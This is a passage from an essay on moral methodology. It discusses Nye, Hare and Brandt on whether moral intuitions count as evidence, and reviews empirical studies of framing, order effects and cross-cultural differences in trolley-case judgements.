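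Nye imagines an English aristocrat who beats his peasants for trivial reasons but treats other aristocrats scrupulously. The aristocrat thinks the reasons against beating someone are weaker if that person isn't a gentleman. We ask him what makes someone a gentleman, and he realises that it is having certain parents, education and manners. He now finds it more plausible that the reasons against hurting people depend on how badly it hurts them. But his old principle still fits more of his judgements about cases. If he keeps it for that reason, he puts his prejudices above what he has learned by examining them. Nye thinks philosophers make the same mistake when they prefer a less plausible principle because it fits their judgements about cases.

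Kamm is one of Nye's main targets. To fit her judgements about helping near and distant strangers, she proposed that physical distance matters in itself, partly because people are "locatable beings". Nye replies that a slaveholder could just as well defend the importance of skin colour by pointing out that people are coloured beings.

This is a powerful criticism of principles whose only merit is that they fit the verdicts. It is less clear that Nye can stop judgements about cases from counting against principles. He discusses the claim that nobody has to do more to help just because others are not doing their share. Suppose two children are drowning, and the only other person who could help walks away. Saving one child will ruin your $200 shoes, and saving the second will also ruin your $200 jacket. The claim implies that you may save one child and leave the other to drown. Nye says that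 the case not only conflicts with the claim but also helps us see how petty it is, which makes it less plausible in itself.

Many people would say the same about utilitarianism and the organ case. The claim that we should always do the most good sounds right to them until they picture the healthy visitor on the operating table. If that counts as clarifying the principle, a judgement about a case can defeat a principle, and Nye's rule excludes much less than it seemed. If it doesn't count, Nye needs to explain how it differs from the case of the two children. He could say that the test is whether the principle itself comes to seem less plausible, but the aristocrat could also report that equality lost its appeal once he pictured treating a peasant as an equal.

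### Whether readers accept the stipulations

Nye's doubts apply to all judgements about cases, but artificial cases have further problems. According to an article in the New Statesman (2025), some trolley cases are so convoluted that it is hard to see why we should trust the intuitions they elicit. Complexity alone is not a serious objection, since a long description can be clear. A greater worry is that readers may judge a different case from the one the philosopher described, as when they doubt that the push will work.

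Readers also fill in details the philosopher left out. *Thomson's Turn* suggests that most people assume the man on the footbridge does not consent, because the agent has to push him. The workman on the side track has not consented either, but nothing about the switch draws attention to this. A philosopher who compares the two cases may therefore think that only the means of killing differs, when readers' assumptions about consent differ too. A laboratory researcher can often measure whether other conditions stayed the same, but a philosopher cannot tell from a verdict alone what readers were assuming.

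Thomson dealt with one such assumption by changing the case again. Someone might think it is permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley because track workers accept the risks of their job. So she replaced the workers with young children, and then with people who had been shoved out of helicopters, and turning the trolley still seemed permissible. This is a good remedy, but it only works for assumptions that somebody has thought of.

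McMahan points out that students from very different religious and cultural backgrounds often agree about trolley cases, and that disagreement tends to grow as people move from cases to principles. This is good evidence that the verdicts are not random reactions to strange stories. But people could agree because they make the same unstated assumption or share the same evolved bias.

### Whether generality matters

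Huemer argues that an intuition's generality matters to how likely it is to be correct only because it affects which errors the intuition is prone to. Generality is therefore a rough and sometimes bad guide to reliability. "People are entitled to keep whatever they earn" is very general, but the rich have a self-interested reason to accept it, whereas someone judging an imaginary trolley case usually has nothing to gain from either verdict.

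Generality is also a matter of degree. *Intuitions about Cases and Principles* (Galan Tames 2018), a master's thesis, defends reflective equilibrium, although Nye supervised it. Galan Tames notes that we can widen a judgement about saving one person to cover two, twenty or a hundred, and narrow a principle about all human beings to those in Latin America. There is no sharp point at which a case becomes a principle. Galan Tames argues that judgements of both kinds can be equally plausible, and that equally plausible judgements should have equal weight unless there is a particular reason to distrust one of them.

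Nye would object that we cannot identify distortions without relying on principles. The judgement that it is wrong to let the child in the pond drown probably owes something to emotion. If we discarded it for that reason, we might be left with the less emotional judgement that we need not give to charity. To know which emotions mislead us, we need some view of what matters. This is a good argument against discarding every emotional judgement. Huemer, however, treats an emotional cause only as grounds for suspicion, and we can often test that suspicion by changing details of the case.

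In a later blog post, also called *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer gives the best argument he can find for utilitarianism and says that he feels sympathetic to it on some days, until he remembers the organ-harvesting doctor. Self-interest is unlikely to explain that reaction, since someone who could be any of the six people is five times as likely to be a patient as the donor. Disgust at cutting up a healthy person is a more likely explanation. But running the pump that fills one patient's room with lethal fumes also seems wrong, and it involves no cutting.

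## Hare and Brandt: no moral opinions as evidence

Huemer and Nye both trust some moral intuitions, though they disagree about which. R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt thought an ethical theory should not rest on any. Both were utilitarians who hoped to replace moral opinion with facts and logic, but their methods were very different.

Hare spent three and a half years as a prisoner of the Japanese during the Second World War. *John Rawls and R. M. Hare* (Kuklick, 2022) reports that Hare later wrote that examples of cultural diversity had ended his belief in a universal moral standard known by intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes an unpublished paper from 1949–50 in which an interpreter tries to persuade the commander of a prison camp not to send sick men to build a railway. The interpreter gets the commander to see exactly what he would be choosing,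 without appealing to intuition, and then has to leave the choice to him.

### What "ought" commits a speaker to

Hare thought the word "ought" has two logical features. It is prescriptive, so anyone who sincerely says that a person ought to do something is telling them to do it and wants it done. It is also universal, so anyone who makes a moral judgement about one situation has to make the same judgement about every situation exactly like it, regardless of who is in which position.

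In Hare's main example, a debtor (call him Arthur) owes money to Beth, who owes money to Clive. The law allows creditors to put debtors in prison. If Beth merely says "I will put Arthur in prison", Hare has no argument against her. But if she says that she *ought* to, she accepts a principle that also covers her own debt, and so prescribes that Clive put her in prison. She probably can't bring herself to prescribe that. The argument still applies if Beth has no debts, because her principle also covers an imaginary situation in which she is in Arthur's place.

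So far this is a version of the Golden Rule. To get to utilitarianism, Hare added that Beth cannot properly imagine being Arthur without taking on his preferences, and that she must give them the same weight as her own. Suppose her wish to imprison him has a strength of 4, his wish to stay free has a strength of 10, and the outcome affects nobody else. She cannot prescribe prison, because his wish is stronger. But if Arthur owed money to Beth and two others who felt as she does, their wishes would add up to 12, and she would have to prescribe it. The result is a form of utilitarianism in which the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by strength.

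Beth might be so convinced that debtors deserve harsh treatment that she would accept prison herself. In 1963 Hare conceded that his argument did not work against such a "fanatic". He later argued that an ideal like hers is one more preference, which counts for no more than an equally strong preference of Arthur's. Hare accepted that Beth could still avoid the argument by making no moral judgements at all. The camp commander could presumably avoid it the same way.

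### Whether the argument rests on words alone

Hare said that this kind of thinking appeals only to intuitions about what words mean. That is doubtful even for the first step, since people often say "I ought to, but I won't" and seem to mean it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that "he ought to have got home by now" does not imply that he has, whereas "he must have got home by now" comes much closer. Hare replied that "ought" aspires to be as strict as "must", and that careful moral reasoning has to use it that way. But this is a proposal to use the word more strictly, which someone could reject without misusing English.

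Hare also had to say which preferences count. Many people have strong preferences about what their neighbours eat or whom they sleep with. These count if imagining being someone means taking on all their preferences, but not if it means taking on only their preferences about their own experiences. Hare was inclined to count all preferences, but the meaning of "I" hardly determines whether he should. Most people would decide by asking whether a neighbour's disapproval *should* count against what someone eats, which is a moral question.

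Hare's treatment of ideals is just as contentious. Ross thought he knew that promises are binding. Hare can treat this conviction as a mere preference for promise-keeping only because he held that moral judgements are prescriptions, not descriptions of moral facts. If that theory of moral language is wrong, his argument gives no reason to weigh Ross's conviction against other people's wishes instead of asking whether it is true.

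Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, concludes that Hare's utilitarianism rests on a substantive moral intuition. The demand to give equal weight to equal interests is a good candidate. Hare (1984), in *Rights, utility, and universalization*, finds it mysterious that critics who believe in a right to equal concern object when utilitarians meet this demand. But a critic can think that equal concern forbids locking Arthur up to please three creditors. Hare and this critic disagree about what equal concern requires, and the meaning of the words doesn't settle the disagreement.

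Hare could insist that anyone who refuses equal weight has misunderstood "ought". He would then need a sharp distinction between what a moral word means and what it applies to. *Non-Foundationalism, Holism and Considered Moral Judgements* argues that his attack on reflective equilibrium depends on the same distinction. The distinction is often hard to draw. Someone who denies that tormenting a cat is cruel may have misunderstood the word or may have a bad moral view. Munzer doubts that even very good philosophers can always separate the linguistic part of an intuition from the moral part.

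### Archangels, proles and the sheriff

Utilitarianism also faces cases in which its verdicts seem repugnant. In one of the best known, a sheriff can prevent a mob from lynching several people by hanging one innocent man, whose innocence will never come out. Hare (1978) answered such cases in *Moral Conflicts* by dividing moral thinking into two levels.

At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they mostly learned as children, such as "don't lie". At the critical level, they use facts and logic to work out what they can prescribe for everyone. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who needs only critical thinking, and a "prole" who is incapable of it and has to get his principles from other people. We are somewhere in between. We cannot learn principles of unlimited complexity, we are often in a hurry, and we easily persuade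 ourselves that a convenient lie does more good than harm. So we need intuitive principles, and we need critical thinking to choose them and to decide between them when they conflict. The best set of principles is the one that leads people who accept it to act most nearly as an archangel would.

Hare compared holding a firm moral principle to wearing a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it is rational to make a habit of wearing one. A vivid story about a driver who was lucky to be thrown clear of a burning car is no reason to stop. Similarly, a firm principle against killing innocent people can be worth having even if it gives the wrong answer in a few strange cases.

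Hare thought this explained why people can feel guilty about doing what they are sure is right. He imagined hiding a young woman in his luggage to get her out of East Berlin. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, he lies and feels guilty, though he is sure he ought to lie. He thought he would be a worse man if he felt nothing. Similarly, a utilitarian should want sheriffs to find it repugnant to hang the innocent. We would expect this repugnance if utilitarianism were true, so Hare denied that it is evidence against the theory.

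But we would expect the same repugnance if Ross were right and there were a separate duty not to injure people. Hare's explanation therefore doesn't support utilitarianism over Ross's view. It shows how a utilitarian can accommodate the sheriff case, provided there is some other good reason to be a utilitarian. For Hare, that reason has to come from the argument about "ought".

Bernard Williams made a different objection, that nobody can think at both levels at once. Someone with a decent upbringing sees hanging the man as a terrible wrong, while the archangel sees that reaction only as a means to satisfying preferences. Hare replied that a military commander can think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles of war all at the same time. But the commander will drop a principle without a qualm when it stops being useful. Hare's moral principles are supposed to be harder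 to break, which is why he refused to call them rules of thumb. Williams therefore has a good point that Hare's theory would be difficult to live by. But the theory could still be true, so his objection does not make the intuition about the sheriff count as evidence again.

### Brandt on confidence and credibility

Brandt (1992) did not want to rely on intuitions or on theories about what moral words mean. His main objection to using moral convictions as evidence, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), was that believing a claim strongly does not make it credible. A defendant's face might make a juror 95% sure that he is guilty. If the juror then adjusted all their other beliefs to fit, the case against the defendant would be no stronger.

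Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think people's initial confidence in their moral beliefs matches how credible those beliefs are. Weissbord, in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories*, quotes Brandt's remark that firm conviction gives a moral belief "a status no better than fiction". Making such beliefs coherent would only produce a coherent set of fictions. Brandt also thought people's moral beliefs depend largely on the tradition they grew up in. He wanted them to step outside it, and feared that reflective equilibrium would merely reshuffle their prejudices.

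Brandt was right that confidence alone is poor evidence. Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that moral convictions get their credibility from the process of reflection. Phenomenal conservatives can add that memory would also fail a demand for independent evidence of its reliability. Brandt has shown that people who use moral convictions as evidence need to explain why those convictions deserve trust, but he has not shown that they can't.

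### Cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt proposed replacing the question of what is good with the question of what people would want if facts and logic had influenced their desires as much as possible. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett describes the procedure, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody may influence the person through praise, rewards, prestige, words like "wrong" or an induced state such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in values from outside. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would not.

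Suppose a woman has had an aversion to dogs since one bit her as a child. Whenever she meets a dog, she vividly recalls how rarely dogs bite. By Brandt's definition, her aversion is irrational if this would eventually make it fade, and rational if it would persist however often she did this.

To choose a moral code, Brandt (1990) then asks, in *The science of man and wide reflective equilibrium*, what moral system we would want for our society if we were fully rational and expected to spend our lives in it. He thought we would want a utilitarian code. Weissbord notes that Brandt did not regard it as a serious defect if fully rational people supported different codes.

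Brandt's approach gives people a reason to care about the resulting code, because they would want it themselves. He thought Rawls's theory of justice lacked this advantage. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society, and Brandt doubted that the answer would motivate anyone who knows theirs.

### Cruel desires

Brandt admitted that some desires might be learned so firmly in early childhood that no amount of information would change them, and that his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then be rational, as would those of an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing family, job and friends.

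Cruelty raises a more serious problem. Suppose a man learned as a boy to enjoy humiliating servants. Picturing their distress might not weaken his desire to humiliate them, and might even please him. Under the procedure, no one may tell him that what he wants is wrong.

Brandt can reply that "rational" here means only that having the desire is not irrational, which is not praise. Someone without the desire would not be irrational either. He can also point out that a moral code may forbid people to act on rational desires. The man's servants certainly have a reason to want protection from people like him, and so does he if he could ever end up as a servant himself, since he expects to live under the code.

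This is a good reply if the cruel man is vulnerable or outnumbered, but it is much weaker if he belongs to a secure ruling class whose members share his tastes. They might know all the facts, make no mistakes in logic, and still support a code that lets them humiliate their servants. The servants would support a different code, and Brandt's theory gives no reason to prefer the servants' code.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the related criticism that people choose the utilitarian code mainly because they are already benevolent, not because they have been through cognitive psychotherapy. If so, Brandt has not derived utilitarianism from facts and logic, because the choice depends heavily on a moral attitude that people already have.

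The procedure might also remove harmless desires. Someone who vividly pictured digestion before every meal might stop enjoying food. Brandt replied to such worries that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated thoughts would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that "would" brings back merely conceivable situations. This objection is weak, since it is a fact about sugar that it would dissolve in water, even if it never leaves the packet. But Brandt's reply doesn't help the diner, whose enjoyment really would fade.

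### Whether moral intuitions come back in

Critics of intuition often rely on moral intuitions themselves. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, makes this charge against Singer, who uses neuroscience to dismiss the intuition about the footbridge case but still relies on the claim that five deaths are worse than one. Singer suggests that this claim may be a rational intuition, like Sidgwick's axioms. Lenman answers that it is still a substantive moral intuition, and that preferring it because it stands up better to scrutiny is just what defenders of reflective equilibrium recommend.

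Hare is harder to criticize, because he really did try to rely only on "logic and the facts". Lenman accepts that this is a possible position but thinks it is false. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, likewise denies that anyone can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts.

Hare and Brandt can fairly reply that consistency and knowledge of the facts are not moral opinions. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can agree that people should not contradict themselves or ignore evidence. These demands are also good tests for people who treat moral judgements as evidence. If Beth would withdraw her judgement about Arthur if she vividly imagined herself in his cell, she has some reason to distrust it. But these demands do not lead to utilitarianism by themselves. Hare also has to give everyone's preferences equal weight, and Brandt needs people to be benevolent enough to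 choose the right code.

Sennett objects that Brandt's definition of "rational" leaves no room for desires that are neither rational nor irrational. If information has no effect on the cruel man's desire, we could just as well say that reason has no bearing on it. Brandt might reply that he can define "rational" as he likes, since he is openly proposing a clearer replacement for words like "good". He can, but people still have to decide whether his new question can replace the one they were asking. When they hear that the ruling class would support a code permitting the humiliation of servants, most will conclude that the code is unjust, not that the humiliation is permissible. Brandt could call that conclusion a prejudice, but he would need to explain why the preferences of cruel people, however well informed, should determine how anyone may treat their servants.

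## Whose judgements count, and how stable they are

Brandt asked for a reason to think that confident moral judgements are credible. Experiments cannot supply one directly, because there is no agreed list of moral truths to check people's answers against, but they can reveal some errors. If someone approves of an act when the question mentions the people it saves, but disapproves when the question mentions the people it kills, at least one answer is wrong. Psychologists call this influence of presentation a framing effect. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who has also run experiments on moral judgement, argues that because of framing effects we should not trust moral intuitions without checking them.

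### The box of thermometers

Suppose someone has a box of thermometers and knows that many of them are inaccurate, but not which ones. They take one out and it reads 20 degrees. Even if they happen to have picked a good one, they should not believe the reading until they have checked it in some other way. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks people who know about framing effects are in the same position with their moral intuitions. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in steps:

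1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and they ought to know this, then the intuitions are not justified until some inference from other beliefs confirms them.
2. Where framing influences people's intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing influences people's moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. People ought to know that.
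5. So in those situations, moral intuitions are not justified without confirmation.

The argument targets intuitionists like Ross, who think some moral beliefs need no support from other beliefs. It is less of a threat to people who seek reflective equilibrium, because they already check their judgements against other beliefs. But most of the beliefs available for checking a moral intuition rest on further moral intuitions, which are open to the same doubts. Checking one intuition against another is of little help if both tend to go wrong in the same way.

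### Wording and order

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people trolley cases in different wordings. More people agreed with throwing the switch when asked about saving the five than when asked about killing the one, though everyone knew that five would live and one would die. The order of the cases mattered in one series of dilemmas but had no major effect in two others. Petrinovich and O'Neill stressed that the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

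In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which moral dilemmas are presented sways philosophers less than other people. They gave 17 dilemmas in varying orders to 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 non-academics, according to In-Mind's *Never fear, a moral expert is here*. The philosophers were swayed as easily as everyone else. In one pair of dilemmas, one person was killed either as a means of saving five or as a side effect of saving them. When the killing as a means came first, 70% of respondents rated the two equally, compared with 54% when the side effect came first.

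The order of the cases even seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. 62% of the philosophers endorsed it if they had seen the side-effect cases first, but only 46% if they had seen the other cases first. This would be a problem for reflective equilibrium, since people would be adjusting their principles to fit judgements that depend on the order in which they happened to see the cases.

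Three years later Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, reported a second study, of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated the switch case and one other, either the push from the footbridge or the version with a trap door. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neither. These were the average ratings:

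| Case | Seen first | Seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Trap door | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The average rating of the switch moved from slightly good to slightly bad, while that of the push stayed clearly bad. Respondents gave the push and the switch the same rating 24% of the time when the switch came first and 45% when it came second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect by telling half the respondents to consider other versions of each case and making them wait 15 seconds before answering. These respondents took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the trolley problem or already had a stable opinion about it. But this time order did not affect how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% and 62%), so the more worrying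 2012 result may have been a fluke.

A more charitable reading of the order effect is that someone who has just condemned the push may notice, on reaching the switch, that turning the trolley also kills a person who would otherwise have lived. Their verdict on the switch would then be better informed than if they had considered the switch first. But that would mean most discussions of the trolley problem begin from the less informed, favourable verdict.

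That explanation does not cover the effects of wording. The same study used a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1981. A disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. In the alternative wording, 600 people will die under the first programme. When the options in this and a similar problem were described by the number of deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they were described by the number of people saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

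Some psychologists defend these answers as reasonable because "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which would make the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people saw, but the answers to that problem moved closer to an even split. They also think experts would have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

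Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report results slightly more favourable to philosophers. They tested five kinds of framing on laypeople and on philosophers who work in ethics. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. The question ended by mentioning either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. This wording influenced the laypeople but had no significant effect on the philosophers. The framing of the disease problem influenced both groups. Across all five scenarios, framing affected both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Wiegmann later accepted that the shark result would not remain significant after a correction for the number of tests, so the philosophers' advantage is uncertain.

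### "You" and "Jim"

One apparent framing effect has not held up. In 2013 Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich published a study in which 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers considered a case where someone can save a group of villagers by shooting one of them. Among the undergraduates, 53% said that the person with the gun was obliged to shoot when that person was "Jim", but only 19% when it was "you". The philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9% for "Jim" and 36% for "you".

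Schwitzgebel (2012) was puzzled by this, because he and Cushman had tried something similar with far more people and found almost no effect. On their seven-point scale, non-academics averaged 4.3 whether the person who had to kill a fellow hostage was "you" or "Nancy". Philosophers averaged 3.9 for "you" and 4.2 for "Nancy", which was not a significant difference. A 2008 study had found that 65% of people thought it permissible for "you" to turn a trolley and 90% thought it permissible for "John". A large replication project failed to reproduce that result in 2018, according to FORRT's *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, an entry in a database of replications. Horvath and Wiegmann also tested this contrast, as one of five framings, and found no effect in either group.

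Even if the difference were real, it might not reflect an error. Demaree-Cotton points out that people know a lot about their own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's, and some of that knowledge could be morally relevant.

### How many judgements change

Sinnott-Armstrong's second premise is that if framing affects intuitions, they are unreliable. Demaree-Cotton objects that their reliability depends on how often the frame changes someone's verdict. In a study from 1996, people read two versions of a story in which Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. The two are strangers in one version and friends in the other. Among people who read the version about strangers first, 88% judged it worse for Nick to lie to Kathy as a friend. Among those who read the version about friends first, 66% did. The difference is 22 percentage points, so Demaree-Cotton estimates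 a 22% chance that the order determined a given person's judgement. Across the studies in which framing had a significant effect, on average about 80% of judgements would have been the same in the other frame.

This method is a sensible start, but 80% is probably too generous. It assumes that everyone who changes their answer moves in the same direction, and if some people move the other way, the changes partly cancel out. In the car example, the figures are compatible with anything from 22% to 46% of people giving a different answer in the other order. The 80% also measures how often judgements stay the same, not how often they are true, and a slaveholder's judgement about slavery might survive any change of wording.

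On the other hand, a judgement that changes with the frame is wrong in only one of the two frames. If 22% of people would change their answer about Nick, the effect of order guarantees an average error rate of only 11% across the two orders. Sinnott-Armstrong's example of an unacceptable chance of error is 45%, which is far higher than these framing effects alone can establish.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, criticised Demaree-Cotton's method and pooled a much larger body of evidence. The 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, compared positive wordings such as "lives saved" with negative ones such as "lives lost". The average effect was moderate, at half a standard deviation. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the journals, and correcting for this left a small effect of 0.22 standard deviations. With an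 effect of that size, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the positive wording would give the more favourable answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

McDonald and colleagues think even a small effect may be too much when mistakes have serious consequences, as when a moral disagreement ends a friendship. But their figures are averages over groups, and they acknowledge some people may be much more susceptible than others. To find out, researchers have to show the same person both frames. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing and concluded that the results count against the reliability of some moral judgements. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 participants and found that people can reverse their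 ranking of two acts when they compare them directly instead of judging them separately.

People also change their answers when nothing about the question has changed except the characters' names. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas and then asked them again about a week later. In the shark case, 55% gave a different rating the second time, but only 16% moved from one side of the scale to the other. In the footbridge case, the figures were 48% and 10%. Related work from the same research project found that the changes could not easily be explained by people thinking the cases over and finding better reasons, a kind of change philosophers would accept.

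The footbridge verdict is relatively firm. It hardly shifted with the order of the cases, and a week later nine people in ten had not moved to the opposite side. Judgements about the switch, including Thomson's, change more easily.

Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, doubts that framing effects are a form of instability. Psychologists once thought that a dirty desk or a cup of hot coffee could transform people's moral judgements, but those findings have failed to replicate. The effect of wording on the disease problem is solid, and Knobe still feels its pull when he looks at both versions together. The safe option seems right in one, the gamble seems right in the other, and it seems impossible that both answers are correct. These three intuitions are steady but cannot all be true, like the four claims about the two children. This account is plausible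 for the disease problem, but it doesn't explain why someone would reverse a verdict on the same case after a week.

### Firm verdicts and untested ones

Intuitionists can reply to Sinnott-Armstrong that a judgement can shift in degree without reversing. Someone who rates the push 5.5 on one occasion and 5.2 on another still thinks it is bad, which is enough for an objection to utilitarianism. Most of the changes over a week were of this kind. But shifts in degree matter more when a philosopher compares two cases to find out what makes the difference, because whether people rate the push as worse than the switch or the same depends partly on which they saw first.

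They can also say that framing effects in some cases do not discredit all intuitions. Experimenters mostly use strange dilemmas with something to be said on both sides. Research outside ethics suggests that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes, and Demaree-Cotton expects the same of everyday moral convictions, though she says this needs testing. Russ Shafer-Landau, an intuitionist, gives the example of his belief that it is wrong to torture and humiliate a child. It is hard to imagine a change of wording that would alter that belief.

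If we could tell which moral intuitions are reliable, we would no longer have to distrust them all. Sinnott-Armstrong can reply that telling them apart is itself a kind of confirmation. Demaree-Cotton thinks this confuses removing a reason to doubt a belief with inferring the belief from evidence. Suppose a driver sees a red light and then learns that their windscreen is not tinted. The driver has lost a reason for doubt, but still believes the light is red because they see it, not because they inferred it from a fact about the glass. In the same way, learning that framing hardly affects an intuition removes a reason to doubt it without making it the conclusion of an argument. This seems right, but it helps intuitionists only to a limited extent, because once people know about framing effects, how far they should trust an intuition depends partly on psychological evidence.

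Ross would be less troubled than most, since he claimed to know which considerations matter but never claimed to be certain of verdicts about dilemmas. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* tested intuitions about which considerations matter, and Dabbagh reports in *Intuitions about moral relevance* that framing did not affect them. Dabbagh also found more agreement about moral relevance than the earlier study had. These intuitions have been studied far less than verdicts, but these findings are what Ross would have predicted.

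### Trolleys in 42 countries

A judgement can be stable in each person and still vary from place to place. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. On average across countries, 81% accepted turning the trolley in the switch case, 72% in the loop case, and 51% accepted pushing the man in the footbridge case.

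The order of the cases was the same in every country, but the percentages varied a good deal. People were less willing to sacrifice the one person in places where it is harder to leave old relationships and form new ones, especially in Eastern countries. Awad and colleagues suggest that refusing to sacrifice anyone may be a way of showing that one is a trustworthy friend. They collected the answers through a website whose visitors were disproportionately young, male and well educated, so the figures are not representative of people in general. Still, the 51% figure is a problem for philosophers who say that nearly everyone condemns the sacrifice in the footbridge case.

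In all 42 countries, people on average judged pushing the man to be worse than turning the trolley. This shared ordering may be more useful than their verdicts on whether each act is permissible. Utilitarianism implies that if the results are the same, pushing the man is no worse than turning the trolley. Someone who thinks both are permissible, but that the push is worse, therefore also disagrees with utilitarianism.

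In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues tested what affects people's judgements about sacrificing one person to save others, with about 27,500 participants in 45 countries. They varied whether the agent used physical force and whether the victim's death was a means or a side effect. Physical force made the sacrifice less acceptable in the Western, Southern and Eastern groups of countries. In the Western group, force mattered more when the harm was intended, but the evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive elsewhere. Participants' answers were not strongly related to how individualistic or collectivist they were.

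A reaction that people share across the world can still be a mistake. Many philosophers who study these cases, including Kamm, do not think that pushing matters in itself. If people everywhere were sensitive to pushing, that would not refute these philosophers, but they could not dismiss the reaction as a local custom.

Philosophers disagree about how much philosophical intuitions vary across demographic groups. Joshua Knobe has argued that they are surprisingly similar. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery replied with a survey of studies that found differences between cultures and other groups, and accused him of giving a misleading picture of the research. Part of the dispute is about what counts as variation. Knobe emphasises that changing a case tends to move different groups' judgements in the same direction, but this can be true even if the groups start from very different places. The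 trolley studies found both a shared direction and different starting points. Their results are reassuring for a philosopher who wants to know what difference a feature of a case makes, but a philosopher who cites "our" verdict on a case has to specify which group holds it.

### Philosophers as experts

Some philosophers think that ethicists can ignore lay intuitions, just as physicists do not ask the public about physics. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, an international survey, reports that most of the philosophers who responded believe philosophers are better at both analysing and judging moral problems.

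Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, distinguishes two ways philosophers might be better judges. They might be masters, whose judgements are far better than other people's, or they might only be more resistant to distortion. In chess, which has real masters, an average club player would beat an international master in roughly one game out of 175. Horvath argues that if philosophers were masters in this sense, their verdicts should at least be very different from laypeople's, but in the few studies that have compared them, they mostly are not. The framing studies also don't support the claim that philosophers are much more resistant to distortion.

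There is a good explanation for this. Chess players improve because they make thousands of decisions and soon find out which were mistakes, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on whether it was wrong to turn the trolley. Philosophers do get prompt criticism of their arguments, so they are probably better than most people at noticing that two judgements are inconsistent or that a principle has an unwelcome implication. This is a reason to listen to their arguments, but not to give their first reactions extra weight.

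### The public

In 2017 Alice Baderin argued that philosophers should get some of their data from the public. She proposed using surveys to collect considered judgements about cases, which philosophers would then use in looking for a reflective equilibrium. Her main reason is that philosophers' judgements about cases are more likely to be tainted by the principles they hold. For example, defending utilitarianism for thirty years could affect whether a philosopher finds it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others.

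Surveys also let researchers test whether the order of cases affects people's judgements. A single philosopher can't meet the trolley cases for the first time in both orders, but researchers can give each order to half the sample, measure the difference and discount the judgements that change most. In a large group, random errors also tend to cancel out, though shared prejudices, such as the ancient Athenians' acceptance of slavery, do not. Respondents may also spend less than a minute on a question, which is too little time to form a considered judgement.

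Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane proposed a version of reflective equilibrium for public policy in 2021. Their example is an online survey in which millions of people said whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Respondents tended to favour the young over the old, and people of high social status over people of low status. Savulescu and colleagues think governments should treat such preferences as one input to policy and test them for coherence with ethical principles. A preference for sparing people of high status would be hard to reconcile with those principles. They would give public preferences more influence where reasonable people disagree.

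This seems a fair way to make policy, partly because citizens have a claim to be heard about rules that will bind them, whether or not their moral judgements are reliable. So the proposal is less help in deciding whether public opinion is evidence for or against an ethical theory.

### People of exceptional virtue

Aristotle thought that the good person judges each matter correctly. Linda Zagzebski has built a theory on a related idea in *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017). People picked out water by pointing to samples of it before anyone knew its chemical composition. Similarly, Zagzebski thinks we can pick out good people by admiring them, and then study them to find out what goodness is. On this approach, the best data would be the judgements of the people we still admire after careful reflection.

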